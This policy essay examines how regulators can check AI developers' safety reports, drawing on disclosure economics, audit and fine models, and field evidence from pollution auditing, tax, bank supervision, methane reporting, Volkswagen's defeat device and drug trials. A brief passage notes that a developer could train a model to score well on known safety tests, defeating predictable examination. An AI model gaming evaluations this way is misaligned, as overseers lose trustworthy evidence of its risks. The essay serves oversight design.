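A reader who knows how many results the sender chose from may benefit from the selection. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares random results with the same number of results picked as the best from a larger set. It finds that selection always makes the evidence more informative under some noise distributions and always less informative under others. For a single reported score whose noise has cumulative distribution $F$, selection helps if $-\log F$ is log-concave, as it is for the normal distribution, and hurts if $-\log F$ is log-convex, as it is for the exponential distribution.

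The spread of the best score gives some intuition. With normal noise, the best of five scores overstates the truth by about 1.16 standard deviations on average, but a reader who knows this can subtract it. The corrected score has a standard deviation of 0.67, compared with 1 for a single score. Exponential noise has a longer upper tail, so the best of five is more likely to contain an unusually large error, and its standard deviation is about 1.21, compared with 1 for a single score.

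This qualifies the view that cherry-picking ruins evidence, but it probably offers little reassurance here, because pass-or-fail tests like the one above do not meet the condition for selection to help. In the 2018 version of their paper, Di Tillio and colleagues also found that readers tend to do worse when they do not know how many results the sender chose from, as is usual for readers of an AI developer's report. A company could solve this by stating how many runs it did, though an outsider would need the test logs to confirm the number.

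Di Tillio and colleagues add that a reader who could forbid the sender from selecting which results to report might prefer to allow it, because a sender who can pick favorable results has a reason to collect more results. Strict reporting rules could therefore reduce testing.

### Reasons not to know

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows when a duty to disclose discourages firms from studying their products' risks. In its model, a firm can pay to find out how much harm its product causes. Having to disclose the findings makes them less valuable to the firm, so fewer firms pay for them. Kolt and colleagues' warning that disclosure duties may deter developers from rigorous testing rests on the same logic.

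Dye's model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a company earns $100 million multiplied by the safety score that others give its model. If it has to disclose whatever it finds, it earns $50 million on average when it tests. Without a test, others assume average safety and it also earns $50 million, so the test is worth nothing to the company.

If the company may instead stay silent, and the market values a silent company as if it had scored one third, the company earns $33 million without a test. With a test, it reveals a good result, hides a bad one, and earns about $56 million on average. It would therefore pay up to $22 million for a test, whereas under a duty to disclose it would pay nothing. Being able to hide a bad result raises the profit from testing, while the market's suspicion of silent companies lowers the profit from not testing.

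This example exaggerates the problem. In Polinsky and Shavell's own model, information keeps some value under a duty to disclose because a firm can adjust its price to what it learns. With a linear demand curve, the information is worth half as much to the firm as it is to society. AI developers have another reason to test, since a company that discovers a dangerous ability can add safeguards before anyone gets hurt.

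Polinsky and Shavell conclude that voluntary disclosure can be better for society than mandatory disclosure because companies do more tests when disclosure is voluntary. Some of the extra tests bring good news, and customers then buy products they would otherwise have avoided. This argument seems unlikely to apply to catastrophic risk, because a regulator mainly needs the bad news, and under voluntary disclosure companies keep the extra bad news to themselves.

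Polinsky and Shavell note that if the government could regulate testing perfectly, it should also require disclosure, because disclosure could no longer discourage testing. A duty to test would reduce $q$, the share of companies with no evidence. Silence would then look more suspicious, and unravelling could start again. If $q$ fell from 25% to 1%, companies could hide the worst 9% of results instead of the worst third.

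Regulators rarely know enough to write such a rule well. Polinsky and Shavell mention that US bicycle manufacturers have to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and don't have to test how durable the cables are. Mattress manufacturers have to test how a mattress withstands a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. A list of required AI tests would probably go out of date faster, as models gain abilities its drafters did not foresee. An examiner who can test the model directly can add new tests without waiting for new rules.

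A duty to disclose known risks also requires someone to establish what the company knows. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can sometimes do this by issuing subpoenas and compelling testimony under oath, but that private auditors cannot. Illinois's act, which requires auditors from 2028, gives them access to documents but no power to question people under oath. If Polinsky and Shavell are right, these auditors will find it hard to confirm that a company has no further evidence.

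Polinsky and Shavell also consider strict liability, under which a firm pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers expect full compensation, so what the firm discloses does not affect whether they buy. The firm still wants to know its risks because it will pay for any harm. These results hold only if the firm can pay. A large developer could probably survive a $1 billion accident, but no company could compensate people for the worst catastrophes that AI researchers worry about.

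### Checking and punishing

Up to this point no company has been able to lie. Suppose now that it can, and that a false report would gain it $G$. The regulator audits the company with probability $a$, an audit detects the lie with probability $d$, and the fine is $F$. A company that cares only about money reports honestly if

$$a \times d \times F > G$$

A low cap on fines can make it impossible to deter false reports. Suppose a false report lets a company avoid a release delay that would cost it $20 million, and the maximum fine is $1 million, as it is for one violation in California. Even if the regulator audits every company and catches every lie, the company still gains $19 million by lying, so adding inspectors would not deter it.

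Without a cap, the fine would have to exceed $G/(ad)$. If the chance of an audit is 10% and the chance that the audit detects the lie is 50%, the threshold is $400 million. The EU's maximum fine for a developer with $50 billion in revenue is $1.5 billion, which would deter the same lie as long as the chance of being both audited and caught was above about 1.3%.

Legislators could instead tie the penalty to what the company gained. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, studies a seller that can ignore its duty to disclose but pays damages in proportion to the buyer's overpayment if someone finds out. Suppose the chance of discovery is 40% and the damages are twice the overpayment. If the seller keeps the original price, it expects to pay back 80% of what it gained by hiding the information, so hiding is still profitable. For any price that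 buyers will pay a silent seller, it hides exactly the same results as it would with no penalty.

Larger damages can even lead to less disclosure. Buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a silent seller's product, which makes silence more attractive. A fine that goes to the state should not have this effect, because buyers never receive it.

Audits also cost money, so a regulator has to decide whom to check. Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) studies people whose circumstances others can observe only by paying to verify them. The model offers an explanation for why many loans are simple debt contracts. The lender needs to check the books only when a borrower claims to be unable to repay in full, because a dishonest borrower would make the same claim.

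A dishonest AI developer would claim that its model is safe, so a regulator that wants to catch lies should send many of its examiners to companies whose reports are reassuring. It also has good reasons to visit companies whose reports are alarming, such as containing the danger, but those companies are less likely to be lying.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, argue that a regulator can find violations more cheaply by charging companies less if they report their own. Suppose the fine for a violation that an examiner discovers is $100 million and the chance of discovery is 10%, so a violator expects to pay $10 million. If the regulator charges $10 million, or slightly less, for a violation that the company reports, the company may as well report it. Violating the rules costs about as much as before, so deterrence hardly changes, but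 the regulator saves the cost of examining companies that report.

The discount for confessing has to be larger if examiners are unreliable. If they miss half of all violations, the expected fine falls to $5 million, so the fine for confessing has to fall too. With a maximum fine of $1 million and a 10% chance of discovery, the fine for confessing would have to be $100,000 or less, so leniency can reveal violations but can't make up for a weak penalty.

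Kaplow and Shavell also work out how often to examine companies that admit to violations of different severity. Let $s$ be the maximum total fine, $r_i$ the reduced fine for the violation that a company admits, and $\bar{r}$ the highest of these reduced fines. The chance of an examination should be

$$p_i = \frac{\bar{r} - r_i}{s - r_i}$$

If the maximum fine is $100 million and the reduced fines are $10 million for the worst violation and $5 million for a moderate one, the regulator should examine 10% of companies that report no violation, about 5% of those that admit a moderate one, and none that admit the worst. As in Townsend's model, the regulator checks the most favorable claims most often, because a company that has admitted the worst violation has no worse one to hide.

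Self-reporting backed by audits is hard to sustain politically. If it works, companies report honestly and the audits find almost nothing, so a legislature may conclude that it is wasting money on them. But if the regulator stops auditing, companies no longer have a reason to report honestly.

Outside checks may also change how much companies volunteer. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that under some conditions, when concealing or falsifying information is costly, each informed party reveals more if the others do. When disclosure is costly, each reveals less if the others reveal more, and better outside information can leave the recipient worse off. A developer that fears leaks to competitors might write a thinner report if it knows that government testers will examine the model anyway. Regulators should therefore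 not assume that direct access simply adds to what they learn from reports.

### What the models leave out

Unravelling depends on readers treating silence as bad news, and laboratory experiments have tested whether people do. The models also mostly assume that a company understands the evidence it has, so they do not account for honest errors such as Anthropic's miscounted survey answer. Reducing penalties for companies that confess cannot reveal such an error, because the company does not know it has made one. Heavy penalties for false statements might make companies more careful, but might also lead them to write reports too vague to be called false.

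Grossman assumes that the buyer and seller will never deal again, because this gives the seller the strongest reason to mislead. But frontier developers report to the same few offices repeatedly. If being caught in a lie also costs a company $R$ in lost trust, the condition for honesty becomes $a \times d \times (F + R) > G$. In the example with a $20 million gain, a $1 million fine and a 5% combined chance of audit and detection, $R$ would have to exceed $399 million. A loss that large is conceivable for a company with $50 billion in annual sales. However, customers and investors who would punish a lie might also punish honest bad news, which increases the gain from lying.

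Examiners make mistakes too. Kaplow and Shavell allow for this by supposing that an examination misses a real violation with probability $q_0$ and finds a violation where there was none with probability $q_1$. The expected cost of breaking the rules, compared with obeying them, is then

$$p \times s \times (1 - q_0 - q_1)$$

If examiners miss 30% of violations and wrongly accuse 20% of innocent companies, deterrence falls by half. False accusations weaken it as much as missed violations do, since a company that may be punished anyway has less reason to comply. They also create an injustice in Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, where all the violators have already confessed and the only companies punished after an examination are innocent.

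To use this formula, a regulator would need to know how often its examiners are wrong. It may be able to find this out for questions that can be settled with logs, such as how many times a company ran a test. This is much harder for questions such as how much AI has sped up a company's research, on which even METR's team did not fully agree. An examiner can rarely show that a company's answer to such a question is a lie, so even a very large fine may have little effect on what the company writes.

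## Experiments with checked and unchecked reports in other industries

Theory does not settle how readers treat a missing result, or how much reports change when companies expect a check. Researchers have studied both questions in the laboratory and in several industries, using lotteries or outside events that determined whose reports were checked. Factories in India, taxpayers in Denmark and banks in Italy all looked worse once someone they had not chosen examined them, and the new picture was probably more accurate. The Indian experiment is the most relevant to AI laws because it compared auditors hired by the company with auditors assigned by someone else.

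### Whether readers treat silence as bad news

Unravelling depends on readers assuming the worst about whatever a company leaves out. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a simple game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. A sender saw a secret number and could reveal it or stay silent, and a receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more for higher guesses whatever the number was, so a silent sender probably had a low number.

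Senders revealed favorable numbers and hid unfavorable ones. On average, they accurately predicted what receivers would do, so they had good reason to hide bad numbers. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they repeatedly saw the true numbers afterwards. With that feedback, senders moved towards full disclosure.

A state regulator rarely gets this kind of feedback, because in most quarters nothing will reveal whether a developer's summary left something out. Unless an examiner sometimes shows officials what a summary omitted, they could easily stay as trusting as the players who never saw the answers.

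A duty to disclose only partly solves the problem. In *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018), senders had to report a secret number from 1 to 10 truthfully but could choose how complicated to make the report. A sender could have the computer show a single number or a list of up to 20 positive and negative numbers that added up to it. For example, a 2 might appear as 7, −9 and 4. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the secret number. In the main sessions, 294 people played 30 rounds each, taking both roles and learning the true number after every round.

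Senders used lists of more than five numbers over half the time. They tended towards short lists when the secret number was 8 or more and long ones when it was 3 or less. Receivers guessed too high when senders used long lists to hide low and middling numbers, so the tactic benefited senders, and 30 rounds of feedback did not eliminate the error. In the 2018 version, Jin and her coauthors attributed the error to overconfidence. They thought receivers knew that long lists tended to hide bad news, but trusted their own arithmetic too much to allow for it. In the version published in 2022, they were less definite and acknowledged that receivers may instead have been naive about why senders chose long lists.

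This game is probably the closest laboratory match to a compelled self-report, because every report in it was accurate and complete. Officials have more than a minute to read a report on an AI model, and they can use software for the arithmetic. But they also have to judge which of many test results matter, and people may be just as overconfident about that.

### Auditors whom the factory hires

The obvious remedy is to have someone check the report. Since 1996, Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required its more polluting factories to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and sends a report to the state pollution board. The board recertifies audit teams every two years, an audit firm may work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who files inaccurate reports can lose its certificate.

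Everyone involved thought the pollution audits were unreliable. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees, or roughly $480, for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably reporting measurements they had not taken.

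The researchers and the pollution board ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants. A lottery left about half under the old system. For the others, the researchers chose the auditor at random and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. They also sent engineers from independent colleges on unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, they paid auditors between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

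Near the end, the engineers also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. Duflo and colleagues could then compare what auditors reported with what engineers found in both groups. Their estimates imply roughly the following figures across all pollutants:

| | Auditor hired by the plant | Auditor assigned and re-checked |
|---|---|---|
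| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore removed about four fifths of the false reports of compliance. Much of the cheating had been modest. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors hired by the plants put 73% of readings in a narrow band just under the limit and 7% above the limit. The engineers found 19% in that band and 59% above the limit. They would have found the same cluster as the auditors if the plants had really been keeping their emissions just under the limit.

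Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. Their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants the researchers had assigned to them, where their income didn't depend on the plant's goodwill, than at plants under the old system. Because the same firms reported more truthfully under the new system, it is hard to argue that it simply attracted more honest auditors.

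The experiment cannot show which change produced the effect, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution at the assigned plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but the bonus was not randomly assigned. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Auditors could collect a higher fee and still make up the readings if nobody re-checked them, and an auditor known for leniency would still win more business if plants chose their own auditors. This reasoning seems right, and it implies that copying only the cheapest part would be a mistake.

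Plants with assigned auditors also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference, and limiting the influence of extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The cuts came from the worst polluters, probably because the board mostly reserves its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over a limit, and in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

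Better auditors did not reduce the number of missing reports. Around 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year, with or without the reform. Duflo and colleagues suspect that, under the old system, these included especially dirty plants.

### Reports that someone else files

Another way to deal with a self-interested reporter is to get the figure from somebody else, as tax authorities do when employers report what they paid their staff. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied over 40,000 Danish taxpayers, half of whom were randomly selected for thorough audits. In the working-paper version, the evasion rate was 0.3% for income that third parties reported and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported.

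Third parties reported 95% of all income. Together the figures imply an overall evasion rate of about 2%:

$$0.95 \times 0.3\% + 0.05 \times 37\% \approx 2.1\%$$

Almost nine tenths of the evasion came from the 5% of income that taxpayers reported themselves. However, the experiment randomized who was audited, not which income third parties reported. People with a lot of self-reported income, such as the self-employed, may differ from employees in other ways, so the gap between 0.3% and 37% is not purely an effect of third-party reporting. The 37% may also be too low, since even a thorough audit can miss cash payments.

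China's government suspected local tampering with air pollution figures and replaced human reporting with automatic monitoring, starting on different dates in different cities. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) made 654 comparisons of reported pollution just before and just after each switch. Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. If the new figures were right, the old ones had left out about a quarter of the pollution.

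Changing a monitor would not make the air dirtier that day. New equipment can shift readings even if nobody has cheated, so the 35% may not all be due to tampering. But in the working-paper version, Greenstone and colleagues found more underreporting in cities with higher true pollution, which also had more to hide. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after automation, so people had apparently believed the earlier figures and protected themselves too little.

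### Inspecting a bank's judgement

Many statements in an AI developer's report are opinions about risk, and no instrument can measure them, so bank loans are a better comparison than chimney dust. A bank has to decide which of its loans are "non-performing", meaning that the borrower has stopped paying or probably won't repay in full. This is partly a judgement, and banks have a reason to be optimistic because bad loans reduce their reported profits.

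In *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision*, Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues (2020) studied unexpected inspections of Italian banks. Inspected banks were chosen almost at random, so the researchers could compare them with similar uninspected ones. Inspected banks were more likely to reclassify loans as non-performing afterwards. Passalacqua and colleagues infer that banks tend to understate their losses, and to keep lending to struggling firms, unless someone audits them.

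A loan that is reclassified after an inspection was not necessarily labeled dishonestly at first, because a bank might move a borderline loan into a worse category just to satisfy the inspector. AI developers could likewise revise a report just to satisfy an examiner who will return next year, and it would be difficult to tell from the new report whether the company had corrected its assessment or only changed the wording.

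Demartis (2026) compared two kinds of supervision at large euro area banks between 2020 and 2024. In an on-site inspection, supervisors examine one bank's risks and internal controls in depth. In an off-site targeted review, they survey many banks less intrusively. After on-site inspections, banks set aside more money against losses on commercial property loans, relative to the size of those loans, and the increase lasted. After targeted reviews, the increase was immediate but soon faded. This is about the closest available comparison of direct access with remote review, although supervisors do not choose banks for inspection at random.

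Supervisors can still find some problems without a visit. *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision*, by Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, examines the Central Bank of Brazil, which uses software to help decide where to intervene. The interventions led banks to reveal inconsistencies in the credit risk they had reported. This kind of analysis probably works best with many comparable figures, which no regulator of frontier AI yet has.

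### When the examiners left

The most dramatic evidence on losing direct access comes from a botched office move in the 1980s. The regional office that supervised savings and loan associations (American lenders that mainly made home loans) had to move from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. According to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*, 37 of the 48 people in its supervision department quit instead of moving. Only two field agents remained to monitor almost 500 institutions across 550,000 square miles.

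The lenders still had to obey the same regulations as those elsewhere, but Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) found in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* that they made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital. More of them failed, and the failures cost more, partly because the depleted office took longer to close insolvent lenders. In a 2018 version of the study, Kandrac and Schlusche report that similar institutions under a different supervisor showed none of these patterns, so a regional slump is an unlikely explanation.

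In 1986 regulators brought in 250 staff from other districts for six weeks of examinations. The additional risk-taking stopped after they arrived, according to an earlier version of Kandrac and Schlusche's paper from 2017. Kandrac and Schlusche measured what lenders did, not whether their reports were honest, but their study suggests that rules restrain companies much less when hardly any examiners are available to visit.

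Smaller losses of access seem to matter too. According to *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, when a US bank regulator closed field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks nearby. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (2017) adds that the effect was stronger where the closure lengthened the drive between the bank and its regulator. Nearby supervisors can pick up information that financial statements do not easily show. They can also become too friendly with the banks, and evaluators with desks at an AI company face the same risk.

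### Who picks the checker, and when reports change

In all the field studies with favorable results, the reporter had no say in who or what did the checking. Researchers assigned the Gujarat auditors, governments sent the tax and bank examiners, and the Chinese monitors were machines. Gujarat's old system had certificates, rotation and penalties, but its auditors still produced false reports on a large scale. A checker's independence from the reporter seems to matter more than its formal qualifications.

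Reports also improved before anyone had examined them. Denmark's tax authority sent randomly chosen taxpayers letters threatening an audit. Kleven and colleagues found that these letters raised self-reported income, and that letters stating a higher chance of an audit raised it more. People who had been audited also reported more income the following year. In Gujarat, auditors who had recently had a surprise re-check at a plant under the old system became more accurate at such plants, though Duflo and colleagues offer this only as tentative evidence.

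This is how deterrence should work in theory, and it means a regulator need not check everything. But these people had reason to believe the threat. A legal power that officials have never used, such as the European Commission's power to evaluate a model, may deter companies less until they have seen it used.

### A handful of companies

Illinois's audits look a lot like Gujarat's old system because the developer will choose and pay the auditor. Even if the fee cannot depend on the result, an auditor who writes a harsh report could lose next year's contract. The licensing of auditors that the draft federal bill would introduce resembles Gujarat's certificates, which did not prevent false reports. The bill's provision for overseeing auditors could help more if officials repeated some of the auditors' checks.

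There is reason to expect better of AI auditors, because they are unlikely to compete by charging less than the measurements cost, and the few organizations that can do this work have reputations to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation gives auditors better incentives in concentrated markets, but add that recent American history, including the failures of credit rating agencies, suggests reputation is not enough without regulatory oversight.

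A lottery like Gujarat's would be awkward for frontier AI, where there would be few participants. The Gujarat experiment used 42 audit firms in its first year, whereas only a few organizations have examined a frontier developer in depth. An auditor may also need months to understand how one developer runs its tests. For such cases, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. A regulator could do that without a lottery by choosing the auditor itself and paying from a fund to which all developers contribute.

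The small number of companies makes checking easier in one respect, because a regulator can examine all of them every year. It can then randomize over claims instead of companies. Suppose that a model report contains 40 claims that someone could check against logs or raw data, and that three are false. An examiner who checks eight of them at random, the same 20% as in Gujarat, will find at least one false claim with probability

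$$1 - \frac{32 \times 31 \times 30}{40 \times 39 \times 38} \approx 0.50$$

Checking 20 claims would raise this to about 88%. The company must be unable to predict which claims the examiner will pick, and the examiner needs insider access to see the underlying evidence.

With so few companies, a regulator can't spot dishonesty in the overall pattern of reports. Hundreds of readings just under a legal limit look suspicious, and re-checks at a sample of plants can confirm the suspicion. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" is a single report close to a threshold, and a company could write the same sentence whether it had understated its speed-up or the speed-up really was just under two.

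### Few hard numbers

The Gujarat bonus worked because the researchers could base it on the engineers' readings. Nobody has an equivalent measurement of how much AI has sped up a company's research, or of the chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe. A regulator could pay two examiners according to how closely they agreed, but this would encourage them to guess each other's answer or settle on a conventional one.

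The Italian inspections are more encouraging, since they changed reports that rested partly on judgement. But bank inspectors can sort thousands of loans by common rules, and supervisors can eventually find out whose judgement was good by seeing which borrowers repay and which default. Estimates of catastrophic risk can almost never be checked this way. If a developer puts the risk from a model at 1% and a year passes without disaster, the true risk could still have been 10%.

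Many of these judgements rest on facts that somebody can check. By examining the material behind Anthropic's summary, METR found the missing survey answer that the company had counted as negative. An examiner could also recount test runs, rescore a sample of answers or confirm when staff started using a model. Developers could automate some of these checks, as China did with its monitors. A system that recorded every run of a dangerous-capability test would show whether a company had reported its first result or the best of five.

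Automatic records are less trustworthy when the company owns the computers that store them. Third parties could fill some gaps. A cloud provider may know roughly how much computing power a customer used for training, and business customers see some of the failures of released models. Neither would know much about what a developer's own staff do with a model that nobody else can use, so that part of a report is most like the 5% of Danish income for which the tax authority had only the taxpayer's word.

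## Reported figures and declarations set against independent findings

Few regulators can run a lottery like Gujarat's. More often, a company or a government files a report, and someone later measures the same thing or obtains the records behind the report. Comparing the two shows the size of the gap but not its cause, because a lie, a bad method and a slip can all produce the same difference. The comparison also reveals little about unchecked reports, since people tend to check the ones they already doubt.

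Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 reports are false. Examiners check 50 reports because of tip-offs and find that 30 are false. Anyone who looked only at the checked reports would put the failure rate at 60%, twelve times the true rate of 5%. Many well-known scandals also came to light because someone was already suspicious, so they are better evidence of how reports go wrong than of how often they do.

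### Methane from oil and gas

Oil and gas companies release methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, through leaks and deliberate venting. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires large facilities to report their emissions and uses those reports as one source for a national inventory. Both the companies and the EPA mostly estimate emissions by counting equipment and multiplying by an emission factor, the average amount each type of equipment releases, instead of measuring the gas directly.

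Aircraft with methane sensors can check the totals. Evan Sherwin and colleagues combined about a million aerial measurements from six producing regions and estimated that an average of 3% of the gas produced there escaped, compared with a federal estimate of roughly 1% for the country (Stanford University, *Methane emissions from U.S. oil and gas operations cost the nation*, 2024). The 3% figure is the one first published, and the team has since released *Data and code for correction to 'US oil and gas system emissions'* to accompany a corrected version of the paper.

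A second team flew over 12 basins that together produce 70% of US onshore oil and gas. MacKay, Benmergui and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessment of methane emissions from US onshore oil and gas production* that 1.6% of the gas escaped, compared with 0.4% in the EPA inventory for the same areas. Each flight lasted about two hours, in daylight, and some basins had only one. The flights took place in 2023 and the inventory figures were for 2020, but MacKay and colleagues think it unlikely that emissions changed enough in three years to explain the difference.

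Part of the gap may arise because the EPA assigns only 21% of onshore oil and gas methane to the areas the team measured, where most production takes place. But this can't explain the whole gap, because the team found about 7.9 million tonnes a year in those areas, more than the EPA's estimate of about 7.7 million for all onshore production in the 48 contiguous states. The EPA's total could be right only if the remaining 30% of production leaked practically nothing.

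Emission factors can produce errors this large without any dishonesty, because a few sites release most of the gas. In four of Sherwin's six regions, fewer than 2% of emitters caused at least half of emissions. Imagine 100 wells, of which 98 leak 1 kg an hour and two leak 100 kg. The true total is 298 kg. Engineers who measure ten wells at random to set an emission factor will miss both of the big leaks with probability

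$$\frac{90 \times 89}{100 \times 99} \approx 0.81$$

They would then estimate 100 kg in total, a third of the true amount. A company that applied their factor would fill in its form correctly and still report a figure that was far too low. An auditor who checked whether the company had followed the instructions would find nothing wrong.

Companies may still prefer a method that makes their emissions look lower. In 2024 the EPA finalized a revised rule that includes very large leaks and other sources that companies could previously leave out. The National Security Archive (2026), which obtained agency records through a freedom-of-information request, quotes an energy analyst who told a private trade meeting that the rule would be a "major PR headache". One consultant predicted that some companies' reported emissions would rise four to ten times, though another expected an increase of only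 about 16%.

Most of the oil and gas industry lobbied to keep the federal reporting program, because it uses the data to reassure investors, but asked for more discretion over how to calculate methane. One trade group wanted companies to use more of their own emission factors and more advanced measurement technology. That could make the figures more accurate, or merely lower, depending on whether anyone checks them. Companies that can influence the method also have less need to misstate the result. The EPA has proposed going much further by suspending most oil and gas reporting until 2034, and that proposal was still pending in August 2026.

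Independent measurements also disagree with each other. Sherwin's team found that emissions in the Colorado and Pennsylvania areas it surveyed were no higher than EPA estimates, while MacKay and colleagues found that methane emissions exceeded the inventory in all 12 basins they studied, including the one around Denver. The two teams covered different years and areas and compared their results with different official estimates. A regulator should therefore be wary of treating a single outside measurement as the truth.

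Colorado uses outside measurements to correct companies' methane reports in bulk. In 2024, researchers at Colorado State University arranged flights over oil and gas sites across the state, using three aerial technologies, to help the state set a default factor for the difference between measured and reported methane. The team says operators did not know about the flights in advance. If the factor were 1.5, a company that reported 100 tonnes would count as emitting 150. This brings the state's total closer to actual emissions without anyone having to prove misconduct. But applying one factor to every company is unfair to those that reported accurately and still too lenient on the worst underreporters.

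### A car that recognized the test

To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer must show that the car meets pollution limits in a laboratory test, run on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds. In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They were working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit that had hoped to show that American diesels were cleaner than European ones and was not acting on a tip-off.

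A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both cars met the limit in the laboratory. A third car, a BMW, met the limit in the laboratory and mostly stayed within it on the road, which made faulty instruments an unlikely explanation for the Volkswagens' high readings.

Volkswagen had written software that recognized the laboratory test, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls at full strength only then. The road tests alone could not prove this. For more than a year after the results came out in 2014, the company blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. It recalled nearly 500,000 cars for a software fix, but emissions on the road stayed well above the limit. It admitted the deception in September 2015, when regulators were threatening to withhold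 approval of its 2016 models.

Government testers who repeated the standard laboratory test would have seen the same clean result as the company. Direct access is therefore much less useful when the examiner's test is predictable. An AI developer could train a model to do well on a known set of safety questions, and an examiner who repeated those questions would learn very little.

### Banks' estimates of their own risk

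Large banks that trade securities estimate every day how much they could lose. They typically report a figure that their losses should exceed on only one day in a hundred. Supervisors use this figure to decide how much capital the bank needs, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The estimates can be checked against later trading results. If they are accurate, losses should exceed the reported figure on about 2.5 days in a year of 250 trading days.

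In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) used such excess losses to measure how honestly banks reported their risk. They found that banks had substantially more excess losses in the quarter after their equity capital fell, so they had been reporting too little risk. The under-reporting was especially large when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most needed accurate figures.

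The international rules introduced in the 1990s suggest why a weak bank might underreport its risk. A bank had to hold capital of at least three times the risk figure it reported. The multiplier rose to 3.4 after five losses above that figure in a year, 3.75 after eight and 4 after ten.

Suppose a bank's true figure is $100 million but it reports $80 million. Its capital requirement falls immediately from $300 million to $240 million. If its trading results follow a normal distribution, it can expect about eight excess losses over the next year, and the higher multiplier then brings the requirement back to $300 million (3.75 × $80 million). The bank gains almost nothing in the long run, but it gets months of relief while it is short of capital.

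Counting the days when a bank's losses exceed its reported risk figure cannot reliably identify which banks understate their risk. Even a bank with accurate estimates has about an 11% chance of five or more such days in a year, assuming that the days are independent. A bank whose losses exceed its figure twice as often as they should still has about a 44% chance of having fewer than five. Researchers can find the bias by pooling data from many banks and quarters, but a supervisor looking at one bank often couldn't prove it.

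In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) compared banks' risk reports without waiting for losses. They studied syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to the same borrower and each gives regulators its own estimate of the risk. Banks with less capital reported lower risk, particularly for large, risky and opaque loans. Their estimates also explained less of the variation in loan prices than those of well-capitalized banks, which suggests that they contained less information.

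Two lenders can honestly disagree about a borrower, but that would not explain why the banks that most needed a low figure tended to report one. Frontier developers mainly assess their own models, so a regulator has no equivalent of a shared loan on which to compare their assessments. It could create a similar comparison by having several examiners assess the same model independently.

### Complete results for the regulator, incomplete ones for doctors

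A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. It can be much more selective about what it submits to medical journals. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared FDA records with journal articles for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The FDA found that the drug had clearly beaten a placebo in about half of the trials. In the journals, 94% of the published trials seemed to be successes.

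Some failed trials were never published. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that the results of 23 of the 74 trials were unpublished, including 60% of the trials of sertraline (Zoloft). Journal articles presented other failed trials as successes. The standardized effect of the drugs was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, so doctors who relied on the journals would have thought the drugs were about a third more effective than they were.

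Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with 30 trials of four newer drugs in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*. Journals had accurately reported 11% of the unsuccessful trials of the older drugs, compared with 47% (seven of 15) for the newer ones. The exaggeration of the effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and it almost disappeared when the researchers included only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved.

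Two of the remaining cases show how subtle selective disclosure can be. The maker of desvenlafaxine had two unsuccessful trials, which were published only as a combined analysis. The article used a different statistical method from the primary one to account for patients who dropped out, and the combined result became statistically significant. It reported that the individual trials had failed, but only from the fifth page of the results section onwards.

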